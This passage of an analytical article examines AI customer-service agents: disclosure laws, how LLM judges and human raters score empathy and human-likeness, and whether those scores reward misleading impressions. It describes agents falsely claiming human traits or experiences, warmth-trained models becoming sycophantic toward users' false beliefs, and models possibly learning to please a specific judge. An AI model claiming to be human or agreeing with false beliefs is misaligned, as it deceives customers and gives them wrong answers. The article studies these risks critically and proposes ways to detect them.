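| Anthropic's constitution | Allowed | Emma must still not deny being an AI | Subject to general honesty | No right, but Emma should say what it can't do |

None of these rules would make the retailer rename Emma or remove the "um". But California and Maine require disclosure when a reasonable caller is likely to take the agent for a person, and without the opening words, the human name and the "um" would be good evidence of that.

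The opening disclosure is probably sufficient in most of these places, but a company could easily undermine it. If Emma rushes through "AI assistant" while the caller is still finding an order number, a prosecutor could argue that the disclosure was not conspicuous. The caller might also hand the phone to a partner who didn't hear the disclosure. AB 1609 doesn't expressly require Emma to repeat it, but a reasonable person in the partner's position could easily be misled. To qualify for Utah's safe harbour, a retailer would need Emma to keep identifying itself as an AI throughout the call.

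If the caller asks, "Are you a real person?", the safest answer everywhere is "No, I'm an AI assistant." Utah's law requires disclosure at that point. In California, answering "Yes, I am" would break the state's ban even if the agent had clearly said at the start of the call that it was an AI.

The disclosure laws don't prohibit an agent from saying "I understand how you feel", even though it might irritate an angry customer. The sentence doesn't claim that the speaker is human, and a caller who remembers the opening words knows that software is speaking. "I'm a mum, so I know how you feel" would be different, because only a human can be a mother in that sense, and a Californian prosecutor could reasonably treat it as a claim that Emma is human. AB 1609 leaves other legal duties in place, so general laws against misleading customers could also apply to a sympathetic sentence that caused a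 real loss, such as a false assurance that Emma had asked someone to look into the case.

What a company must disclose can also depend on how Emma detects a customer's emotions. Under Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act, a company that uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it. The definition covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which can include the sound of someone's voice. If Emma detects anger in a German caller's tone, the retailer has to disclose that as well as the fact that Emma is an AI. If Emma only picks up the words "I'm furious", the retailer just has to disclose that Emma is an AI, even though the caller hears the same reply.

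## How agents are scored for empathy and human-likeness

These laws let a company decide how warm or human Emma should sound. One way to decide is to grade the agent's conversations for qualities such as empathy, clarity and human-likeness. The grades can determine which model the company buys and which replies it uses to train the next version, so it matters what earns a high grade and whether graders agree.

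### From a conversation to a score

To evaluate an agent, a company can grade real conversations from its records or have a language model play the customer. Simulated customers let it test five agents on the same complaint about a late parcel without putting a real customer's refund at risk. However, a simulated customer may be easier or harder to satisfy than a real one.

Someone then writes criteria that describe what earns a low or high mark. A human rater or an LLM judge (a large language model that grades another system's conversations) gives a mark for each criterion, often from 1 to 5.

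The company then combines the marks, and its method can change the result. Suppose a reply to the parcel customer gets 5 for human-likeness, 5 for tone, 4 for remembering what the customer said and 2 for dealing with the request. The average is 4, which looks good, but the reply fails if the company requires at least 4 for dealing with the request.

Another method is to show the judge two replies to the same message and ask which is better. An LLM judge's choice can depend on which reply comes first. Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, therefore asked about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a tie if the judge changed its choice.

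They also graded replies one at a time, and the two methods ranked some models differently. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model they had trained on banking conversations, averaged 3.72 out of 5, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 3.77. But in direct comparisons, the small model won 49.7% of the time and Gemini 37.4%. A different Claude model judged the direct comparisons, so the change of method may not fully explain the difference.

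### What a grade leaves out

A grade is an opinion about a conversation from a person or an automated system other than the customer. Companies also collect customer ratings and check what happened after the conversation, and each measure misses something different.

| Measure | Source | Parcel example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | Human rater or LLM judge | "Clear and sympathetic: 5" | Whether the parcel arrives |
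| Customer rating | The customer, usually straight after the chat | Five stars | Later problems, and customers who don't answer |
| Resolution | Delivery records or the customer's confirmation | Parcel delivered on Thursday | How the agent treated the customer |
| Repeat contact | Later contact records | Customer writes again on Friday | Customers who give up |

These measures can move separately. Alibaba's agent clearly lowered customers' ratings, for example, but made little difference to repeat contact.

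In simulated tests, a customer's acceptance can easily be mistaken for a solution. In the complaint tests by Ng and colleagues, a language model recorded "agreement" if the simulated customer accepted a remedy or a reasonable next step. One customer, whose hotel booking had vanished from the website, ended the chat by agreeing to wait two days for an explanation. That would count as agreement, but the test ends there, so it can't show whether the explanation would come.

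### What earns a high mark for sounding human

Cooray and colleagues tested whether small models that a bank could afford to run on its own computers could handle customer service. They ran nine of these models and three larger commercial ones on synthetic banking conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 6,000 replies from each model on four criteria, which counted equally toward the overall score.

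The "Human-Likeness" criterion measures "how natural and fluent the Generated Response sounds in normal spoken conversation". A highly robotic reply gets 1, a natural but somewhat stiff one gets 3, and a reply that is "Fully natural, smooth and human-like" gets 5. The definition concerns flow and rhythm, so a reply could earn a 5 without claiming any feelings. The scale has no score for a reply that sounds too human.

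"Tone and Clarity" covers "verbal tone, emotional intelligence and clarity of expression", and the judge also considers empathy, politeness and professionalism. A clearly worded reply with standard professionalism gets only 3, while a 5 requires a reply that is "Highly polished, clear, respectful and well-balanced". Because one score combines all these qualities, a warm but slightly confusing reply could get the same 4 as a cool but perfectly clear one, and a company couldn't tell them apart from the score alone.

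The other two criteria are whether the reply uses the earlier conversation well and whether it deals with the request. Three human raters applied the same criteria to 500 replies from each of eight models. The table shows results for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that scored highest, and for the best of the small models that people also graded.

| Model and grader | Human-likeness | Tone and clarity | Use of context | Dealing with the request |
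|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, LLM judge | 4.32 | 4.38 | 4.08 | 3.81 |
| GPT-4.1, people | 4.67 | 4.72 | 4.83 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LLM judge | 4.08 | 4.11 | 3.48 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, people | 4.25 | 4.29 | 4.33 | 3.72 |

All twelve models scored lower on handling the request than on human-likeness or tone, so the equal weighting gives every model a higher overall score than it would get for request handling alone.

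GPT-4.1 may have had an unfair advantage with the LLM judge because it had written the final version of every example of a good reply that the judge saw. But the human raters, who didn't see these examples, also ranked GPT-4.1 first, so the examples alone don't explain its lead.

### Marks for communication and efficiency

Laskar and colleagues graded whole conversations instead of single replies. To score well on communication quality, an agent must be concise and natural, ask one question at a time, and avoid repeating itself or continually reintroducing itself. The criterion does not mention empathy, so Maya could get full marks without telling the parcel customer that she understands how they feel.

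Resolution efficiency measures whether the conversation took a reasonable number of turns for the task, without unnecessary backtracking. A separate criterion covers whether the customer got what they needed.

Neither communication quality nor resolution efficiency affects whether a conversation passes overall, so GPT-5.4 could communicate well and still fail more than half of its conversations. A pleasant manner can't make up for a skipped identity check, though it could if the scores were simply averaged.

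Laskar and colleagues also used ordinary software to check facts that need no judgement, such as whether the agent had called the required tools. Ministral 8B, a small model, passed these checks in 86.8% of conversations, but the LLM judges passed it in 10.8% on average. These checks can confirm that an agent looked up a parcel but not that its advice about the parcel was sensible, so the researchers also needed judges.

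### Three kinds of justice

Ng and colleagues took their criteria from research on how customers react when a company tries to put things right. Customers care about three kinds of justice, which concern what they receive, how the company treats them, and how it reaches its decision. The researchers simulated 2,500 complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery companies, and scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for each kind of justice.

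Interactional justice is how fairly and how well the agent treats the customer. An agent would score well if it recognised that a customer's parcel was a birthday present and asked whether Thursday would be too late, but poorly if it apologised repeatedly and then asked for the order number again.

Procedural justice calls for a clear, open and believable process. "The parcel is at the depot, and the courier will collect it on Wednesday evening" meets this standard if it is true. A customer learns very little from "I've escalated this to the relevant team."

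Distributive justice is the fairness of the outcome, given what went wrong, how it affected the customer and how responsible the company was. Refunding the delivery charge may be fair for a late parcel but not for a lost one. An agent can refuse an excessive demand and still score well.

The instructions for interactional justice include "Do not reward politeness, fluency, or generosity by themselves". In the case of the vanished hotel booking, GPT-5 apologised and promised an investigation. It then asked in successive messages which card the customer had used, which room they had chosen, how often they had clicked "Pay now" and what the subtotal was, while the customer asked it to stop. Each message was polite, but under the criteria, questions that delay progress or make the conversation circular lower the mark.

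An agent can treat customers better without being given a new personality. When researchers gave GPT-5 a written procedure for handling complaints, its average score for interactional justice rose from 3.17 to 3.86, and its average for distributive justice rose less, from 3.83 to 4.07.

### How far LLM judges agree with people

In Cooray and colleagues' study, the LLM judge and the human raters ranked the eight models they both graded in the same order, though the humans gave scores about 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on average. The matching order is encouraging for a company choosing between models. But averages over hundreds of replies can agree even when the scores for individual replies do not, and finding bad conversations requires accurate individual scores.

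To test agreement on individual conversations, Ng and colleagues had three people grade 200 of them and compared the grades using Spearman correlation. The correlation is 1 when two graders rank the conversations in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

| Kind of justice | People with each other | GPT-5 with people |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Procedural | 0.83 | 0.81 |
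| Distributive | 0.77 | 0.79 |

GPT-5 agreed with the three human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favors GPT-5, because the researchers measured its agreement against the raters' combined scores, which are more consistent than any one person's.

A judge can rank conversations well and still score them inaccurately. Llama 3.3 70B's scores for interactional justice had a correlation of 0.79 with people's scores, but they were off by an average of 0.70 points, twice GPT-5's average error. A company could use such a judge to pick the better of two agents, but not to enforce a rule that every conversation must score at least 4.

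Ng and colleagues compared four LLM judges and found that each was most generous, relative to the others, to agents from its own model family. The bias was largest for Llama, at 0.27 standard deviations, and smallest for GPT-5, at 0.09. The ranking of the agents stayed broadly the same whichever judge they used, but this kind of bias could change the order of agents with similar scores.

For the same complaint and the same model, GPT-5 gave lower scores to agents that wrote more in total, especially for interactional justice. Ng and colleagues suggest that wordiness itself can be poor communication. Poor handling could also cause the extra length, since an agent that handles a complaint badly may need more messages to finish it.

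Laskar and colleagues had five LLM judges grade every conversation. On average, two judges gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 84.2% of conversations. Chance could explain much of this agreement because most conversations failed, and two judges that each failed 80% of them at random would still agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.52.

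The judges disagreed about manner as well as about passing. One judge gave GPT-5.4 nano, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, 2.80 for communication quality, while another gave it 4.06. A company using only one judge would therefore conclude that the model communicated poorly or well depending on which judge it used. The study had no human raters for comparison, so it can't show which judge was more accurate.

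### Where empathy is harder to judge

*HEART* (2026) tests replies to people who are grieving, overwhelmed or in conflict with someone. People and LLM judges chose the better of two replies. The LLM judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (79.5%). These results may not carry over to customer service.

Agreement between the LLM judges and people fell to 61.3% in emotionally ambiguous cases, which is unsurprising because people had no clear consensus in these cases either. When the judges differed from people, they tended to choose warm replies that weren't specific to the conversation. For example, a judge might choose "I'm so sorry, that sounds really tough" over a plainer reply that mentions the birthday.

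Adding more judges may not correct this. The LLM judges in *HEART* agreed with each other 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people. Averaging several judges' scores can reduce random errors but can't remove a preference the judges share.

A language model can also play a customer and rate its own conversation with an agent, rather than grade someone else's. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to shop with Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, then built a simulated version of each person to repeat the tasks. The simulated shoppers' ratings were close to people's on objective matters, such as whether Rufus's answers were relevant and coherent.

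The simulated shoppers rated their own satisfaction more cautiously than people did, but expressed a stronger preference for the assistant over ordinary search. A company therefore can't correct simulated opinions by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated shoppers usually agreed with their human counterparts on whether to buy, but chose the same product only about 2% of the time.

### Training an agent on the scores

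Researchers can also use scores to select an agent's training data. Ng and colleagues selected conversations that had scored at least 3 for each kind of justice, checked them by hand and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,125 replies from them. They then trained it on 1,018 pairs of replies, having marked the better reply in each pair themselves.

The small model's average score for interactional justice rose from 2.85 to 3.69, and its overall average rose from 2.95 to 3.58, slightly above GPT-5's 3.44. The average goodwill payment fell from about $86 to $45, so larger offers don't explain the higher scores.

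The test complaints were separate from the training ones, so the small model had not simply memorised good answers. But GPT-5 was the study's main judge, and its scores appear to have helped select the training conversations as well as measure the improvement. The small model may partly have learned to write replies that GPT-5 scores highly. Human ratings of its new replies would show how much of the improvement people notice.

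Cooray and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each reply in the training examples to sound like "a real phone response". Each rewritten reply had to begin by acknowledging the customer's situation and use the customer's name when possible. The small models learned from these replies, so their high marks for human-likeness partly reflect how closely the training examples matched the judges' criteria.

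### Counting humanlike cues

A company can also measure an agent's manner without grading it, by counting humanlike cues. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, counted such cues in about 1.1 million replies that three language models gave to questions from Reddit. An LLM judge marked whether each reply contained each of nine cues. The examples below show how the cues might look in customer service.

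| Cue | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relationships | Claims to have family, friends or a partner | "My nephew has that toy." |
| Personal history | Refers to a past of its own | "I grew up near that depot." |
| Explicit relationship | Claims a bond with the customer | "As your friend, I'd take the refund." |
| Desires | Expresses a wish or ambition | "I really want to fix this." |
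| Agency | Claims to set goals and act deliberately | "I've decided to make an exception." |
| Emotions | Expresses feeling | "I feel terrible about this." |
| Validation | Affirms the customer's view or feelings | "You're right to be annoyed." |
| Empathy | Shows understanding of the customer's experience | "I can see how upsetting this is." |
| Relatability | Appeals to shared human experience | "We've all waited in for a parcel." |

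The list covers only wording, so it would miss a human name, a photograph, a breathing sound or a typing delay. It also describes only the reply, not the customer's reaction to it.

None of the nine cues was common in the replies, and the models differed mostly in their use of emotions, validation and empathy. An agent that handles complaints might well use these three cues more often than a model answering questions from Reddit.

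Two people checked the judge's answers on 150 replies. For eight of the cues, they considered at least 94% of the answers correct. The figures for validation were lower, at 83% and 87%. High figures are weaker evidence of accuracy for rare cues. If only two replies in 150 mentioned a personal history, a judge that always answered no would be right almost 99% of the time and would miss both. The checkers also saw the judge's answer before deciding whether it was correct, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

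A yes or no answer records whether a cue is present, but not whether it is desirable. In the parcel case, the reply that tells a false personal story about the nephew would probably count for personal relationships, personal history, emotions and relatability. The sympathetic reply would count for empathy and perhaps emotions. Companies could use the same counts differently. One might treat every cue as a point in the agent's favour, while another might ignore expressions of empathy but remove any reply that claims a personal history.

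A human-likeness score gives its highest mark to the reply that sounds most like a person. Cooray and colleagues built a similar preference into their direct comparisons. If two replies were very similar in quality, the judge had to pick the one that felt slightly more natural and better connected to the conversation.

A score can also reward a cue that its criteria don't mention. A company could test for this by giving the judge two versions of a reply that are identical except that one includes the sentence about the nephew. If that version consistently gets a higher mark, the score rewards the cue.

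## Whether those scores reward misleading impressions

A company that chooses or trains its AI agents by how human they seem may end up with agents that mislead customers, even if nobody at the company wants that. The argument has four steps:

1. A scoring criterion gives higher marks to replies that seem human.
2. False claims of feeling or experience make a reply seem more human, so they raise its score.
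3. The company buys the agents that score highest, or trains new ones on their replies, and false claims become more common.
4. Some customers believe the claims.

No study has followed an agent through all four steps, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

### How much of the argument has evidence

Some scores reward agents for seeming human, including the one that Cooray and colleagues used, but the criteria of Ng and colleagues don't include how human an agent sounds.

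It is less certain that a false claim raises the score, because nobody has published a test like the one with the nephew sentence. The nearest evidence comes from Kadambi and colleagues, whose participants found a model more human when it was instructed to share their feelings, but that model did not invent a family. A grader who knows that software wrote the reply might find a nephew absurd and mark the reply down, and the score on a criterion that covers only fluency might not change.

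Training on high-scoring replies raises scores, as it did for Ng and colleagues' small model. It would also spread false claims if those claims helped replies score well, but the researchers did not count false claims.

An agent can also pick up a human identity by imitating its training data, even if no score rewards it. The banking conversations that Cooray and colleagues started from include greetings such as "My name is John, how may I assist you today?" The language model that summarised each conversation for training was instructed to keep the client's and the agent's names. A model trained on such material could learn to introduce itself as John. Changing the score would not remove such names from the training data, so a company would have to check both the score and the data.

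Some participants mistook Sara, the food delivery chatbot, for a human, which is direct evidence that humanlike agents can mislead people. But nobody had trained Sara to score well on human-likeness, and fewer people would believe an agent's false personal claims, such as having a nephew, if it clearly identified itself as AI.

### What warmth training did to accuracy

Training an agent to sound warm can also mislead customers by making its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, a Qwen model and Mistral-Small.

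The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies to be warmer, with more empathy, casual wording and validation, while keeping exactly the same meaning. They compared a random sample of 50 rewrites with the originals, then trained each model on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

Both versions of each model then answered questions with known answers. There were 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people checked a sample of its grades.

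The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is not the average for these plain questions.)

The researchers also extended the questions with sentences in which the user expressed a feeling, deferred to the model or stated a wrong answer as their own belief.

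| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| An emotion (average of three) | 8.9 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. The pattern is still worrying for customer service. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with a user's false belief, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

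In the parcel case, a customer might write, "I'm heartbroken, it was for my son's birthday. You refund the whole order when it's late, don't you?" An agent trained to be warm may be more likely to say yes, even though the policy refunds only the delivery charge. Anger did not widen the gap as sadness did, so a company that tested its agent only on angry customers could miss the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth was really the cause:

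- **General ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors. After the researchers adjusted for length, the warm models still made 7.0 points more errors.
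- **Training as such.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Depending on the model and the type of question, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original's to 13 points lower.
- **Instructions instead of training.** Telling three of the models to be warm, without training them, also reduced accuracy, but by less and not consistently.

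The cold versions are the most convincing check because they show that the training process does not necessarily cause this damage. But warm and cold replies differ in more than warmth. The cold ones are also more direct, which may itself make it easier to contradict someone.

The result about instructions matters because many companies set an agent's manner with instructions, as Agnes AI did when it tested a warmer persona. That experiment measured how much people used the service, not whether the answers were right.

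A company can't assume that its own agent would show the same 7.4-point effect. These models answered general questions from memory, while an AI agent can look up the parcel and the refund policy. Newer models may also handle the conflict better. Ibrahim and colleagues say the study could overstate the risk if people rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message. However, complaints often combine all three.

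The study also does not show that human-likeness scores lead models to falsely claim human traits or experiences. The researchers trained models on warm replies and counted wrong answers. They did not train on a score or count such claims. The study does show that a change intended to affect only manner can also affect substance, and that standard tests of ability may not reveal this.

### The same words under an AI label

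Graders often don't know whether a person or an AI wrote a reply, but in many places the law requires companies to tell customers. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of its label. Participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from a person or an AI. The researchers also varied which one participants believed had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI.

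Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The advantage shrank when participants suspected that the supposed person had used AI to help.

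*It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that replies showing an understanding of the person's feelings got almost the same ratings whether they were labelled human or AI. But people found replies that claimed to share the feeling, or to care, less empathetic when they thought an AI had written them.

The AI label lowers some ratings more than others, so blind ratings can put replies in the wrong order. In an invented example, blind raters give 4.5 to "I feel awful for you" and 4.2 to "You needed this by Tuesday, so Thursday may be too late." If disclosure lowers the first rating by 0.6 and the second by 0.1, customers who know they are dealing with an AI will prefer the second reply, by 4.1 to 3.9. A company that trained its agent on the blind ratings would have taught it to favor the first.

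Ratings of clarity may be less likely to reward misleading impressions. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice as less empathetic and less reliable when it was labelled as written by an AI, but just as easy to understand. The drop in empathy was small (0.27 standard deviations) and almost the same when the label named both a person and an AI.

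If customers give the same words higher ratings when they think a person wrote them, a company can raise its customer ratings by making the AI disclosure easier to miss, and a manager whose bonus depends on those ratings has a reason to do so. According to the institute's account, openness about AI may threaten "engagement outcomes and quality scores".

Labelling replies as AI-written may lower their ratings only slightly in customer service, where people mostly want a refund or a parcel. Participants in Hao and colleagues' study barely changed their ratings of the AI's replies to complaints after learning that an AI had written them.

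Part of the penalty may also apply to any stranger, and a human representative is usually a stranger. In *The illusion of empathy*, people rated how authentic a message seemed before and after learning its source. The rating fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when the source was an AI, and almost as much, from 3.80 to 2.15, when it was an unknown person. It rose only when the source was a friend.

Good wording can also earn an AI's replies higher ratings than a human's, even when both are labelled. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between two decks of replies, truthfully marked "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants chose the human deck more often but rated the AI's replies higher. They rated the AI's replies only when they had chosen the AI, which may have favoured it. Customers don't make that choice when an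 AI agent answers every call.

### Two invented agents

An invented example shows how much the choice of score can matter. A company is comparing agents A and B. The resolution figure is the share of customers whose problem the agent solves, and the other two figures are average grades from 0 to 1. Agent B claims to be human, or to have had a human experience, in 20% of its chats, while agent A never does.

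| Agent | Resolution | Empathy | Human-likeness | Chats with a false human claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0% |
| B | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 20% |

The company could combine these figures in at least three ways.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all three | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Resolution 0.8, empathy 0.2, human-likeness dropped | 0.760 | 0.762 |
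| The same, but a chat with a false claim scores zero | 0.760 | 0.610 |

With equal weights, agent B wins easily, although it leaves 60 more customers per thousand with unsolved problems. Most of its lead comes from human-likeness.

Dropping human-likeness and giving resolution four times the weight of empathy nearly ties the two agents. Agent B's empathy score is 0.25 higher, which adds 0.050 to its total at a weight of 0.2, while its lower resolution score subtracts 0.048. The winner therefore depends on the weight the evaluator chooses, and agent A would win if resolution's weight were above about 0.81.

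Neither rule accounts for the false claims. Scoring the chats that contain them as zero would cut agent B's total by a fifth, from 0.762 to about 0.61, if those chats would otherwise have scored the same as the rest. The total would fall to about 0.58 if the claims appeared mostly in agent B's best chats, averaging 0.9, and to about 0.66 if they appeared mostly in poor chats, averaging 0.5, but agent A wins in either case.

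The zero rule is also very strict. Because the agents otherwise score almost the same, agent B would fall behind if it made a false claim in more than about one chat in 380. A company might want that strictness for "I'm a real person" but not for "I feel terrible about this", which many customers take as politeness.

A single number also doesn't show why an agent scored low. An honest agent that solves few problems could also score 0.61, but it would need a different fix from Agent B, which may only need an instruction never to claim to have a human life. The company would then have to test Agent B again, because its empathy grade may have depended partly on those claims.

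### What empathy scores get right

An empathy score can measure something useful, because an agent has to understand a customer's problem to acknowledge it specifically. Ng and colleagues gave agents the customer's whole story at the start, instead of letting it come out during the conversation, and kept the agents' personality the same. All three of the agents' justice scores improved, and the agents dealt with the complaint more directly and responded with more empathy.

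The score is less informative when stock phrases can earn a high one. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* describes ten tactics that people and language models use in empathetic replies, such as validating someone's feelings and paraphrasing what they said. A single sequence of these tactics matched between 83% and 90% of the AI replies, while human replies varied more. A customer who gets the same pattern five times during one complaint may not find it thoughtful, even if a grader who reads only one reply does.

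One of Ng and colleagues' simulated complaints shows how little the phrases can achieve. A 71-year-old wheelchair user reported that a driver had refused to help him and complained throughout the ride. The agent, built on DeepSeek's model, told him that it understood his frustration and gave him a $50 credit. It would not refund the fare or confirm that the driver would stop taking accessible rides during the investigation, and the customer said he would go to the regulators.

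Another defence of warmth is that it helps customers explain what is wrong. Someone embarrassed about a missed payment may say more to an agent that doesn't seem to judge them, and YunYou's truck drivers told the more humanlike chatbot more about themselves. But longer accounts don't always lead to better solutions, and they made no measurable difference in the chats with Lisa, the telecommunications chatbot.

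Simulated customers can't settle this question if they are told how to react to the agent's manner. Ng and colleagues instructed some of their simulated customers to respond more openly when the agent showed understanding. An agent that expressed understanding would therefore learn more from these customers, whether or not real people behave that way.

Companies can also reply that an agent need not mislead anyone to score well. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people in Yin and colleagues' experiment felt equally heard by the AI and by a person when both were accurately labeled, because the AI's better wording made up for the penalty for being labeled as AI. This is a good argument against treating every high empathy score as a sign of deception, but it doesn't justify giving honest and dishonest agents the same score.

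### A scheme that keeps the measures apart

The evidence suggests measuring five things separately, and human-likeness isn't one of them. Any benefit to customers from a natural voice or fluent wording should appear in those five results, and the company has no reason to reward features that don't help customers.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Parcel example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Company records, plus repeat contact within a week | The parcel arrived, and the customer did not have to write again |
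| Accuracy | Checks of the agent's statements against records and policy | The agent offered only the refund that the policy allows |
| Respectful acknowledgement | Graders who know that the agent is an AI | The agent noticed that Thursday might be too late for the birthday |
| False claims | An LLM judge, with people checking a sample | The agent did not mention a nephew |
| Customers' beliefs | A short survey after the chat | The customer knew that software had answered |

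Accuracy should be measured separately because an agent can solve the problem and still say something false along the way. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that the company should test this by asking the same question plainly, with an expression of sadness, with a mistaken belief about the policy, and with both. An agent that gives the right answer only to the plain question isn't ready to handle complaints.

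For acknowledgement, the criteria should give full marks to a reply that identifies the customer's problem and responds to it, even if it claims no feeling. Graders should see the same disclosure that customers see. This removes one known difference between graders and customers, though it won't make graders feel like customers.

To count false claims, graders need a definition they can apply. Claims to be human, to have relatives or to have lived through something are easy to classify. "I've asked a colleague to call the depot" is also easy to classify when the agent has asked nobody, but a checker needs the company's records to know that. "I feel terrible" is harder, because people disagree about whether it is a claim at all. The company could count sentences like this separately and decide later how to treat them. Pawar and colleagues have shown that an LLM judge can record personal history,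 emotion and empathy as separate cues, so the company doesn't have to penalise all three together.

The survey can detect misleading impressions that the agent never states. An agent with a human name, a breathing sound and a badly placed disclosure might say nothing false and still leave a third of its callers believing they spoke to a person. The company could ask, "Who or what answered you: a person, an AI, both, or are you not sure?" It should also ask what the customer expects to happen next, since a false belief about that can do more harm than one about the agent's identity.

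Averaging the five measures would let a high score for acknowledgement make up for false claims. The company could instead set minimum standards for accuracy, false claims and customers' beliefs, and reject or repair any agent that misses one. Among the agents that pass, it would choose the one with the best resolution rate and use acknowledgement to decide close cases. Agent B would fail on false claims. Even if the company could remove them without reducing B's resolution rate, it would still choose agent A because A solves more problems, provided that A met the standards for accuracy and beliefs.

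Running the scheme is harder than asking an LLM judge for a mark out of five. Repeat contact takes a week to measure. People have to read chats, which is expensive and exposes more customers' conversations to staff. To compare two agents fairly, the company also has to assign customers to them at random.

Detecting rare false claims requires large samples. If checkers find none in 300 randomly chosen chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the standard approximation of three divided by the sample size. An agent that handles a million chats a year could then make false claims in up to about 10,000 of them. An LLM judge can search every chat, but people would have to check some of the chats it passes, as well as those it flags, to find the claims it misses.

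Most customers won't answer the survey, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Asking customers whether they spoke to a person may also make some of them suspicious for the first time. The results are therefore more useful for comparing two agents than for estimating exactly how many customers either one misled.

The minimum standards are also judgments, because research can't determine whether a company should accept one false claim in a thousand chats or one in a hundred thousand. Strict limits could make an agent worse to deal with, for example if it reminds customers in every message that it has no feelings. An agent trained to avoid listed phrases may also learn to imply the same things in other words, so the survey is worth keeping even when the count of false claims is zero.

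Nobody has tested this scheme. A company could test both it and the argument about incentives by training one copy of a model on scores for empathy and human-likeness and another on the five separate measures, then assigning customers to the two copies at random. If the first copy made more false claims and left more customers with false beliefs, the company would have direct evidence that the usual scores do harm. If the two copies did equally well on both counts, the company could keep its simpler score and avoid the cost of the five measures.
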